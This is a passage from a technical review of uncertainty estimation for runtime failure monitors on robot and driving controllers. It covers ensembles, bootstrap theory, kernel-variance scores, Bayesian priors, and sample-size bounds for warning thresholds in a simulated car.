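| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |

The ensemble matched the reference better than mean-field inference did, although only mean-field inference is explicitly designed to approximate the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to call ensembles non-Bayesian. But the reference did worst on images altered by noise, blur and similar effects, so a monitor may not need a close approximation to the true posterior. Whether that posterior is uncertain about unfamiliar inputs at all is a separate theoretical question.

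Jain and Bates give a frequentist account, in which the uncertainty is the variation one would see on repeating the whole procedure. They start from the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates the collection of new data. It gives every training example a random weight, trains a network on the reweighted data and repeats this many times. Jain and Bates prove that, as the dataset grows, the mutual information computed from these networks approaches the mutual information under the exact posterior. They then split the bootstrap estimate into two parts:

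I_bootstrap = I_data + I_seeds.

I_data measures how much predictions change when the training data change, and I_seeds measures how much they change when only the random starting weights and data order change. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed and varies only the seeds, so it should capture I_seeds but not I_data.

Experiments on everyday photographs, skin lesions and news articles supported this. I_data was 0.21 to 0.55 times I_seeds, and the ensemble's estimate was 0.83 to 0.94 times I_seeds. These ratios imply that an ensemble captures roughly 54 to 78 percent of the bootstrap total. The ensemble's ranking of test inputs agreed closely with that of I_seeds, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.96.

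The proof applies less well to ensembles than one might infer from these numbers. It assumes that one unique setting of the weights is correct and that training finds the best fit to the data. If both were true, all members would be identical regardless of random seed, and the ensemble would report no epistemic uncertainty. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. The evidence linking seeds to Bayesian uncertainty is therefore empirical and limited to four tasks.

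Still, the frequentist account describes more exactly what the procedure computes. An ensemble weights every member equally, however much posterior probability lies around it. Disagreement among the members shows whether another training run would have changed the answer, but it is a much poorer guide to whether training on different recordings would have. Members trained with different seeds can therefore all make the same error about the overturned trailer.

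### Disagreement between two robot policies

Ensembles of current robot controllers require a lot of computation. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. These models have hundreds of millions or billions of weights, and *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes ensembles and Bayesian methods as often impractical for them. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by using only two policies (controllers that map observations to actions). They fine-tune one pre-trained policy twice on the same data, in different random orders, instead of training two from scratch. The two policies therefore share any errors from the original training.

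Comparing the two policies' actions directly would be misleading. If both have learned to pass an obstacle on the left or right with equal probability, they agree completely, but actions sampled at random from each would differ half the time.

Römer and colleagues avoid this by looking at how the policies generate actions. A flow-matching policy starts with random noise and turns it into an action in small steps, as an artificial time s runs from 0 to 1. At each step the network outputs a velocity v, which is the direction and speed of the next change. Velocity-field disagreement compares the velocities of the two policies at the same intermediate point:

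KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖v₁ − v₂‖² ds.

The left side is the divergence between the two distributions of actions. Its average over all pairs of policies is an approximate upper bound on the mutual information, so the score has a Bayesian justification if the policies resemble samples from the posterior. In practice the method adds up the differences over about ten steps. The factor s/(1 − s) is 1 at the halfway point and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement at late steps gets the most weight. Two identical policies get a score of zero, even if their action distribution includes several ways to pass the obstacle.

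As a failure detector, the score reached a balanced accuracy of 72 percent across two simulated benchmarks and a real robot arm, 8 percentage points more than the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50 percent. The score correctly left 81 percent of successful runs unflagged, compared with 58 and 54 percent for two detectors of unfamiliar images, which often raised false alarms when the scene was new but the robot still succeeded. On the real arm, Römer and colleagues also measured how accuracy falls when they use less computation for the score.

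| Policies compared | Steps compared | Noise samples | Balanced accuracy | Added time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms |
| One, plus a copy with randomly altered weights | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms |

Most of the benefit remains with an eighth of the maximum computation. The method in the last row is especially useful for a small team because it needs no second training run.

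### Measuring distance from the training data

A monitor can also get an uncertainty estimate from a single network by comparing the network's neuron values with those from training. Between 2018 and 2022, before the large robot models, researchers proposed scores based on the distance to the nearest training example, the distance to the average of a class, and the density of training examples in the space of neuron values. In the comparisons that Keller and colleagues review, such methods matched or beat deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

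Researchers are now applying this approach to large models. For a model that handles images and text, *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates how common an input's internal vector is and treats a rare vector as uncertain. It reports a near-perfect correlation between this uncertainty estimate and prediction error. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) proposes an uncertainty proxy that requires no extra computation for detecting failures in flow-based robot policies.

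All distance scores require the network to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. Training rewards a network for ignoring details that don't affect its answers, so the network may map an overturned trailer to nearly the same neuron values as an empty road. Researchers call this feature collapse. Special training can reduce it, but Keller and colleagues wanted a score for existing policies, so they left the network unchanged and accepted the risk.

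### The kernel-variance score

Their score comes from Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from examples. Let z be the vector of neuron values for a new input, and let Z be the vectors recorded from the training demonstrations. A kernel measures how similar two vectors are:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²).

The kernel is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

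Now imagine an unknown function g, such as the correct movement of one joint for each vector z. Before any data arrive, g(z) has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, and the correlation between g(z) and g(z′) is k(z, z′), so similar situations are expected to need similar movements. Each demonstration supplies a value yᵢ = g(zᵢ) plus noise with variance λ. To estimate g(z) at the new input, take a weighted sum Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ. Its expected squared error is

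k(z, z) − 2aᵀk(Z, z) + aᵀ(K + λI)a,

where k(Z, z) lists the similarity of z to each demonstration, K is the table of similarities between the demonstrations, and I is the identity matrix. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best weights, a = (K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z). Substituting them back gives the smallest achievable error, which is the score:

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z).

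The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data, which is always 1. The second is how much the demonstrations reduce it. The inverse matrix stops ten nearly identical demonstrations from counting as ten independent pieces of evidence. The values yᵢ do not appear in the formula, so the score depends only on where the demonstrations lie. Computing it requires no correct answers, so it cannot show whether the policy learned them.

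With a single demonstration at distance r, the formula reduces to

u = 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²) / (1 + λ).

At the demonstration, r is 0 and the score is λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.001 for λ = 0.001. The score rises to 0.22 at a distance of half a bandwidth, 0.63 at one bandwidth and 0.98 at two. Far from all demonstrations, k(z, Z) is practically zero, so the second term vanishes and the score approaches 1. A monitor can therefore use a threshold on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, whereas velocity-field disagreement has no natural maximum.

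### Kernel scores against a two-policy ensemble

Keller and colleagues tested the score on SmolVLA, a comparatively small vision-language-action model, in LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. They trained each policy on 1,437 demonstrations covering three of the ten tasks, and trained a second policy for the ensemble scores. They repeated this three times with different random seeds. They computed the kernel variance from neuron values, using small add-ons called heads. The context head uses neuron values from the part of the model that combines images, instruction and robot position, and the decoder head uses values from a later part, close to the action output.

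Keller and colleagues mainly tested whether tasks with higher average uncertainty had lower success rates. They also checked whether the scores could identify failures among different starting positions of the same task. They measured this as the probability that a failed start gets a higher score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The comparison includes GU, an ensemble score that fits a single bell curve to the actions of both policies.

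| Score | Policies needed | Rank correlation with failure across tasks | Ranking of failures within a task | GPU-minutes to score 500 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, context head | 1 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| Kernel variance, decoder head | 1 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 8.9 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 38.8 |
| GU | 2 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 13.8 |
| Number of demonstrations per task | none | 0.82 | not applicable | not applicable |

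The kernel heads matched the ensemble across tasks, and the context head was almost 50 times faster than velocity-field disagreement. When the team used the scores to choose new demonstrations over 15 rounds, the context head added about 15 GPU-minutes and the ensemble about 15 GPU-hours, mostly for training the second policy. The resulting robots succeeded in 66 percent of runs with the context head, 62 percent with velocity-field disagreement, and 55 percent when the demonstrations were chosen at random. Three seeds are too few to show a real difference between the context head and velocity-field disagreement.

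The factor of 50 would probably shrink in a control loop. It compares the run times of whole computing jobs, in which velocity-field disagreement took almost five seconds per start. Römer and colleagues measured at most 89 milliseconds for the same kind of two-policy score on their robot, though with different hardware and settings. A robot that already runs both policies can save at most the time that the score adds.

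The last row of the table shows that the number of demonstrations for each task predicted success at least as well as any of the uncertainty scores. The policies had seen no demonstrations of seven tasks and almost always failed at them, so a score could do well just by recognising those tasks. Within a task, where a monitor has to tell good starting positions from bad ones, every score was close to chance. This was partly because outcomes varied between repeated runs from the same starting position. After ten rounds of extra training, such differences made up 44 percent of the variation in success, and no score computed at the start could have predicted them.

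### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

To get clearer differences within a task, Keller and colleagues trained new policies on all ten tasks and then disturbed the inputs, for instance by dimming the lights, moving a camera or rewording the instruction. The decoder head now ranked disturbed starts above undisturbed ones 86 percent of the time on average, compared with 80 percent for velocity-field disagreement.

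Separate heads for each input could also show which input was unfamiliar. When the reported position of the robot's hand was off by three centimetres, the context head did not detect the error, but a head that received only the robot's position detected it every time. When the instruction named objects that were absent from the scene, the separate heads did no better than chance, because the words and the picture were each familiar. The decoder head, which receives them in combination, detected the mismatch every time.

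Stronger detection tended to go with a larger loss of success across the disturbances, with a rank correlation between 0.75 and 0.79, but it did not reliably predict the size of the loss. Among the disturbances that the decoder head detected almost perfectly, the loss ranged from less than 20 percentage points to complete failure. Mild image noise raised the score of the wrist-camera head without measurably reducing success. Some rearranged scenes, which the decoder head detected only moderately well, reduced success by about 40 points. A threshold low enough to catch the rearranged scenes would raise false alarms on much of the harmless noise.

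The policies failed in 21 percent of runs even when they started from undisturbed scenes of tasks they had trained on. A monitor based on kernel variance would accept most of these starts, because the variance is low near a demonstration whether or not the policy learned to imitate it.

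## Whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs

The kernel-variance score rises away from the demonstrations by construction. Bayesian networks and ensembles contain no such measure of distance, so their epistemic estimate rises on an unfamiliar input only if the sampled networks happen to disagree there. The expectation that they will disagree goes back at least to experiments that David MacKay published in 1992, and the usual argument for it has five premises:

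1. Many different functions fit the training data.
2. The posterior keeps these functions.
3. They agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.
4. The approximation in use preserves that disagreement.
5. Unfamiliar inputs are where the controller errs.

If all five premises hold, a monitor that rejects inputs with high disagreement also rejects most of the controller's errors. Premise 5 is doubtful because networks fail on many familiar inputs and handle many unfamiliar ones correctly. The other four determine whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs at all.

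### Many weight settings, one function

A network with more weights than training examples usually has many weight settings that fit the data (premise 1), but different weights do not always give different predictions. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves all of the network's outputs unchanged. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) cites such redundancy as a reason not to equate uncertainty about weights with variation in predictions.

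Networks trained from different random seeds give different predictions on some inputs, so premise 1 is fairly safe. It is harder to establish whether they differ on the inputs that matter for monitoring.

### Two hypotheses that differ everywhere

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a thought experiment against premises 2 and 3. A model has only two possible functions, g and h, whose outputs differ for every input. The data come from g, on a limited range of inputs. A small amount of data is enough to identify g, so the epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, including far outside that range.

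Suppose the steering commands of g and h differ by 0.2 on ordinary roads, and the recorded commands scatter around g with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each recording then adds 0.2²/(2 × 0.1²) = 2, on average, to the log odds in favour of g. After ten recordings the posterior odds are typically around e²⁰, or 485 million to one. The same odds apply on snow, which the training set lacks, so even if g and h differ by 1 there, as they might, the variance between them is only about 0.000000002.

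That certainty is justified if g is also correct on snow, but no recording shows that it is. If the prior also included a third function that matches g on ordinary roads but differs from it on snow, recordings from ordinary roads could not distinguish the two, and their relative probability would stay the same however much data arrived. Whether uncertainty remains on snow therefore depends on which functions the prior includes. Unlike the original prior, the one in Young's hidden coin example allows both answers in the unseen region, so the exact posterior always keeps 1 bit of uncertainty.

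### Infinitely wide networks

A real network can represent far more than two functions, so D'Angelo and Henning examined what its posterior looks like away from the data. They avoided approximation errors by using Radford Neal's result that an untrained network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the number of neurons grows, if its weights are suitably scaled. The network's output is a sum of independent random contributions, one per neuron, and the distribution of this sum approaches a bell curve. Later work extended the result to deeper networks. In the limit of many neurons, the posterior variance can be computed exactly with the same formula as the kernel-variance score, using a kernel that depends on the activation function (the non-linear function that each neuron applies).

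D'Angelo and Henning fitted such processes to 20 training points in two clusters on a plane. All the architectures fitted the targets well, but their uncertainty away from the points varied greatly, and for ReLU networks it did not follow the location of the data. On a second dataset of two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty in the centre or between the rings.

Finite networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave similar results at moderate widths, so infinite width did not explain the results. One network fitted the same data well under two different priors over its weights, but its uncertainty away from the data was completely different under each. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) note in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that Bayesian networks often detect unfamiliar inputs only slightly better than ordinary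 ones, and they doubt that poor approximations fully explain this.

### Why distance-based kernels behave better

With the distance-based kernel from the previous section, the prior uncertainty is the same at every input, and only nearby training points reduce it. The posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data near the input.

The ReLU kernel has neither property. For one hidden layer without constants, it is

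k(x, x′) = c ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two inputs and c is a constant. The initial variance k(x, x) grows with the length of x, and two inputs in the same direction are perfectly correlated however far apart they lie. Take a single noise-free training point x′ and a new input x = 10x′. The angle is 0, so the posterior variance is

100πc‖x′‖² − (10πc‖x′‖²)² / (πc‖x′‖²) = 0.

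The model, trained only on the point x′, is also certain about its output at 10x′, because a ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(10x′) = 10f(x′). Its value at x′ therefore determines its value at 10x′, even though 10x′ is ten times as far from the origin. Bias terms and noise weaken this effect in real networks. A distance-based kernel with bandwidth ‖x′‖ would instead give a variance of almost 1 at 10x′.

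Designers can choose an architecture with a kernel better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. For example, networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the distance-based one, and in the experiments with two-dimensional inputs, their uncertainty rose away from the training data.

The distance-based kernel lost its advantage on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 pictures to tell two digits apart, then showed them pictures of clothing. In random pairs of one clothing picture and one familiar digit, the ReLU kernel gave the clothing the higher uncertainty 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 89 to 99 percent for distance-based kernels with various bandwidths. Some clothing pictures are closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits are, so no bandwidth separates them all. The ReLU kernel worked very well here, but no theory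 explains why it should, so the result is only weak support for using it in a monitor that will meet other kinds of unfamiliar image.

### Does better generalisation make detection worse?

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that the knowledge that helps a model generalise can reduce its uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. They fitted two Gaussian processes to noisy points from a sine wave, one with a distance-based kernel and the other with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic version had about half the squared error on test points from the same range (0.014 compared with 0.029). But its uncertainty stayed low far outside that range, because few periodic functions fit the data and those few agree everywhere.

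This is a drawback only if the built-in knowledge is wrong outside the training range. If the wave does continue, the confident predictions are correct, and rejecting them would be a false alarm. A driving network, for example, might be designed so that mirroring the image always mirrors the steering command, which helps it learn left bends from right bends. But if the car strays into the oncoming lane, the view resembles a mirror image of normal driving, and the network confidently keeps the car there because every network in the posterior has the same symmetry and their predictions agree.

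### Random weights on corrupted images

The Hamiltonian reference had the lowest accuracy on corrupted images in the previous section's comparison. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. The Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single ordinary network on clean photographs, but on the most heavily pixelated ones it was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the ordinary network.

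Their simplest explanation involves the corners of handwritten-digit images, which are always black. A weight that multiplies a pixel value of zero never affects a training prediction, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Each network sampled from the posterior therefore has a random weight there. When noise brightens the corner, each network multiplies the new pixel value by its random weight and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which drives the unused weight to zero, so noise in the corner does not affect the trained network's predictions.

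Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same happens for any weighted sum of pixels that is constant throughout the training set. A convolutional layer uses the same weights all over the image, so black corners alone do not cause the problem, but a similar result holds for the small patches that the layer processes. Rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves the regular patterns in these patches, but noise breaks them, and it was among the most harmful corruptions.

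These experiments measured accuracy, and their implications for a monitor are less clear. Random weights on an unused direction should make the sampled networks disagree as soon as an input changes in that direction, as premises 2 and 3 require. A monitor might then catch the resulting errors, but an ordinary network would have avoided many of them, and every correct rejection still triggers the fallback.

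An ensemble has the opposite problem. If every member has learned to ignore an input direction, harmless noise in that direction does not reduce their accuracy, but a hazard that appears there does not make their predictions disagree either. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps the weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many corrupted images, but it should also remove some of the disagreement that a monitor could use.

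### Missing uncertainty between clusters

Even if the exact posterior is uncertain in the right places, an approximation can lose that uncertainty (premise 4). The previous section gave the example of a country road that falls between the city streets and motorways in the training data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that this loss can occur in ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

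The proof for Monte Carlo dropout is short. If dropout does not affect the inputs, the first layer is fixed and the output is Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU(aᵢ(x)) + b, where each aᵢ is a linear function of x plus a constant and the weights wᵢ vary independently. The variance is

Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b).

Each squared ReLU is convex because it is flat on one side and curves upward on the other, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The variance on a straight line between two inputs therefore cannot exceed the larger of its values at the ends. If it is 0.01 for both a city street and a motorway, it is at most 0.01 for every input on the line between them. For mean-field inference, the limit is the sum of the two end values, 0.02 in this example, and it applies only to certain line segments, such as segments of lines through the origin.

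Exact inference does not have this limit. On a dataset with two clusters, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinitely wide ReLU network both gave much higher variance between the clusters than near them. An exact ReLU posterior can be uncertain in a gap, although the one D'Angelo and Henning studied was not uncertain in the gap between their rings.

The theorem does not apply to deeper networks, but they often have the same problem. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, mean-field and dropout approximations can represent any continuous pattern of variance. But after training, the standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Mean-field training lost the uncertainty even when it started from a solution that had it, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

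An active learning experiment on 11,934 records of a ship's propulsion system showed the consequences. Each model repeatedly added to its training set the record on which it was most uncertain. After 50 additions, the exact Gaussian process had an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when records were selected at random. Mean-field inference with one hidden layer had an error of 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random selection, because it never selected records from many of the clusters in the data, including those nearest the middle.

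A test outside the range of the data may not reveal this fault, because a convex variance can rise there. For example, *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the spread of a standard Bayesian network was 1.9 times as wide outside the training range as inside it, but this does not test gaps within that range. Performance in gaps also depends on the approximation used. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a Laplace approximation that treats the output as linear in the weights did far better there than mean-field inference.

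Ensembles do not assume independent weights, but their disagreement can vanish where the exact epistemic uncertainty stays high, as in the hidden coin example. In one of Young's experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the exact epistemic uncertainty did not change.

Young also analyses a model that fits one fixed dataset exactly. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, training never changes the weights in directions that the training inputs do not cover. The variance among the members is then α²‖Px‖², where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and Px is the part of the input x that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. Doubling α quadruples this variance even if the training data stay the same. The ranking of inputs by variance can still be useful to a monitor, because Px is zero for inputs that the training set covers and grows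 as inputs depart from it. However, engineers would have to reset the monitor's threshold whenever they changed α.

### What a little Bayesian treatment fixes

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* gives a partial proof that treating a network's weights as uncertain reduces its overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Softmax confidence tends to approach 1 as an input moves away from the training data along a straight line. For binary classifiers, placing a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps the limit below 1, even if this is done only for the last layer.

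If an input's score has mean m and variance v under the approximate posterior, the confidence is approximately

σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

When the input is multiplied by a large δ, m grows in proportion to δ and v in proportion to δ². The top and bottom of the fraction then grow at the same rate, so the confidence levels off.

The limiting confidence can still be high. With m = 2δ and v = δ², the confidence is 0.84 at δ = 1 and approaches 0.96 as δ grows, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.95 would accept the distant input. Raising v to 16δ² lowers the limit to 0.69, but also lowers the confidence at δ = 1 to 0.68. In the experiments, the prior variance was chosen using random noise images to balance these effects, so the method had some information about unfamiliar inputs in advance.

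For a classifier of two similar kinds of photograph, the last-layer method reduced average confidence from 99 to 51 percent on noise images scaled up 100 times. It also reduced confidence on familiar photographs, from 96 to 76 percent. The theorem does not apply to a classifier of ten digits, because it has more than two labels. With the last-layer method, that classifier's confidence was still 99.9 percent on noise scaled up 2,000 times. A version of the method that covered all layers reduced this to 56 percent.

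The gain was much smaller for realistic images. A classifier for ten classes of photographs assigned higher uncertainty to pictures of house numbers than to familiar photographs 95.8 percent of the time with ordinary training and 96.4 percent of the time with the last-layer method.

In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledge that the earlier limit can be too high. They add a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU neurons, whose variance grows with δ³. The denominator then grows faster than the numerator, and the confidence falls to that of a uniform guess for any number of labels. The process can be added to a trained network and leaves its mean scores unchanged. But the extra variance depends on distance from the origin and is designed to be negligible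 near the training data. An overturned trailer in an image of normal brightness would therefore receive little extra variance if the process were applied only to the input. For this reason, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply it to the network's internal values, which adds variance when those values are unusual.

### Small training sets

The best recent evidence for Bayesian detection comes from small datasets, where the weights are least certain. Raina and Schmah trained classifiers on 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits or on 5,000 photographs (*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, 2025). They compared ordinary networks with mean-field Bayesian ones, drawing 500 networks from each approximate posterior. The table gives the percentage of random pairs in which a score ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one, averaged over four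 unfamiliar datasets.

| Score | 1,000 digits, ordinary | 1,000 digits, Bayesian | 5,000 photographs, ordinary | 5,000 photographs, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 73 | 92 | 90 | 91 |
| Largest raw score | 50 | 94 | 91 | 93 |
| Distance to neighbours in raw scores | 85 | 87 | 82 | 81 |
| The same distance, adjusted for class | 87 | 94 | 90 | 91 |
| Mutual information | not applicable | 90 | not applicable | 69 |

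The Bayesian network's advantage is large for digits and small for photographs, where both kinds of network started from weights trained on a much larger collection. Part of the advantage on digits could come from its higher accuracy (95 percent compared with 88). But with 5,000 digits the accuracies were almost equal, at 98 and 97 percent, and the entropy score still averaged 96 for the Bayesian network and 79 for the ordinary one.

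This supports Bayesian averaging more than it supports premise 3. Mutual information, the only score in the table that isolates disagreement, did worst on photographs. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simple prior they used there. The best-performing scores average the networks' raw outputs, and they can improve even if the networks disagree no more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The study also didn't test deep ensembles, so a team with a small dataset can't tell from it whether five ordinary networks would have done as well.

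### A weaker argument that holds

Uncertainty rises on an unfamiliar input if the prior includes functions that give different answers there, the training data cannot rule them out, and the approximate posterior still includes them. Bayes' rule guarantees none of these conditions. The proofs give a general limit on confidence only for inputs very far from the training data, and camera images are rarely that far from it.

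Engineers can test whether uncertainty rises in an unfamiliar situation if they have recordings of it. For example, they could remove all tunnel recordings from the training set, retrain the networks, and check whether uncertainty rises in tunnels. They should also test situations between two others, such as dusk between day and night, because mean-field and dropout methods can fail there while passing tests at the extremes. If nobody has recorded an overturned trailer, they would have to assume that the networks would disagree about it as they did about tunnels.

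## Warning thresholds on a Bayesian driving controller

A simulator can show what happens after a car acts on an uncertainty warning. Recordings can show whether uncertainty rises in tunnels or at dusk, but not the effect of acting on a warning, because every command changes what the camera sees next. Michelmore and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using Bayesian versions of PilotNet. They trained the network by mean-field variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, then set warning thresholds on its uncertainty.

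The networks took small grey images from one camera and selected a steering interval 0.1 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. The training data covered a right turn on a roundabout and a straight road with and without a stationary vehicle in the way, always in clear weather at noon.

### Staying safe and being confident

The study defines two probabilities. Probabilistic safety describes a whole drive:

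η₁ = P(xₖ ∈ X for every time step k from 0 to T).

Here xₖ is the state of the simulated world at step k, including the car's position and speed. The set X contains the states that count as safe, such as those in which the car is inside its lane and touching nothing. Traffic, weather and sensor noise make the outcome random. Engineers estimate η₁ before deployment by simulating the same scenario many times.

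Decision confidence describes a single camera image o, and the car can estimate it while driving:

η₂ = P(|fʷ(o) − π(o)| ≤ ε).

The controller's chosen command is π(o), and fʷ(o) is the command from a network whose weights w are sampled from the posterior. Decision confidence is the posterior probability that fʷ(o) lies within ε of π(o). If 55 of 100 sampled networks swerve right around an obstacle and 45 swerve left, the controller chooses right with a confidence of 0.55. A large enough ε would make any decision look confident, so the choice of ε matters as much as the choice of thresholds.

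### The three warnings

Michelmore and colleagues combined decision confidence with mutual information, the measure of disagreement between sampled networks.

| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Warning | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | up to 0.45 | none | drives on |
| 0.7 or more | above 0.45 | mutual information warning | slows down |
| from 0.6 to below 0.7 | any | standard | slows down and alerts the operator |
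| below 0.6 | any | severe | brakes and tells the operator to take over |

The mutual information warning covers cases where most networks agree but a minority strongly disagrees. Suppose 80 percent of the networks give a right swerve a probability of 0.99, and the rest give a left swerve 0.99. Decision confidence is 0.8, which triggers neither of the stronger warnings. The mutual information is 0.65 bits (0.453 with natural logarithms), so the car slows down.

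### How many samples the estimates need

Nobody can compute either probability exactly, but both are easy to estimate by counting. A simulated drive either stays safe or doesn't, and a sampled network's command either falls within ε or doesn't. Let η be the unknown probability of success and η̂ the fraction of successes in n independent trials Z₁ to Zₙ, each 0 or 1. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

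P(η̂ − η > θ) ≤ e^(−snθ) · E[exp(s Σᵢ(Zᵢ − η))] ≤ exp(−snθ + ns²/8).

The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, by which each trial contributes a factor of at most exp(s²/8). The bound is tightest at s = 4θ, where it equals exp(−2nθ²). The same limit applies to an estimate that is too low, so

P(|η̂ − η| > θ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nθ²).

To keep this probability at or below γ, it is enough that

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

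For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, θ and γ are both 0.05, and n must be at least 738. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires 18,445 samples, because n grows with 1/θ². Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent at an error of 0.05 increases n much less, to 1,060.

The formula does not depend on the network or the shape of the posterior, so engineers can fix n in advance and run all the samples in parallel.

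### 738 networks for every camera frame

Estimating probabilistic safety from 738 samples requires 738 simulated drives, which a computer can run overnight. Decision confidence requires evaluating 738 sampled networks on every image, which at ten frames a second is 7,380 network evaluations a second.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) ran 128 dropout passes per image on a desktop computer and kept up with a simulator that sent about six frames a second. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) measured 46.9 milliseconds for 128 passes through a similar network on a 16-thread processor. At that rate, 738 passes would take 0.27 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 8 metres. The 18,445 passes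 needed for an error of 0.01 would take nearly seven seconds.

Only the final layers of the CARLA controllers are random, which avoids much of this work but has the same drawback as the last-layer Laplace approximation.

Fewer samples make the thresholds less meaningful. With 128 samples, the same formula allows an error of 0.12, which is more than the gap between the standard threshold of 0.7 and the severe threshold of 0.6. The 95 percent confidence also applies to each frame separately. Keeping every estimate in a minute of driving (600 frames) within 0.05, at an overall confidence of 95 percent, would require dividing γ by 600, which raises n to 2,018.

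Sampling can stop early when the probability is near 0 or 1. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) uses a tighter bound that needs far fewer samples in these cases. The method updates a confidence interval after each sample and recalculates how many more are needed. If every sampled network agreed, a rule of this kind would stop after roughly 155 networks instead of 738.

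Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, test only whether the probability is above or below a threshold. They use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. The program can therefore check after every sample and stop as soon as the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Checking ordinary confidence intervals after every sample would give too many wrong answers, because each check adds another chance of error.

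They tested a related rule, which stops sampling once the most likely label is certain, on 1,000 photographs. It used 48.6 samples per photograph on average, while a fixed sample size of 136 was needed to agree equally often with a 1,000-sample reference. Half the photographs needed 24 samples or fewer, but about a tenth were still unresolved at the limit of 200. In a car, the slow cases would be those close to a warning threshold, where a late decision does the most harm.

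More dropout passes do not necessarily make a better monitor. Grewal and colleagues scored dropout monitors out of 100 on how well they predicted that a simulated car would leave the road, penalising misses more than false alarms. The monitors scored 76 with 32 passes, 73 with 64 and 74 with 128, while an ensemble of five networks scored 90. Extra passes gave a more precise estimate of the dropout variance, but that variance predicted departures less well than the ensemble did.

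### The obstacle test

Michelmore and colleagues placed the car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. In conditions they describe as unknown to the controller, the version trained by variational inference had an estimated safety of 0.00 without warnings and 0.90 with them, both ±0.05. In the conditions it was trained for, its safety with warnings was 1.00, and it never signalled the operator to take over.

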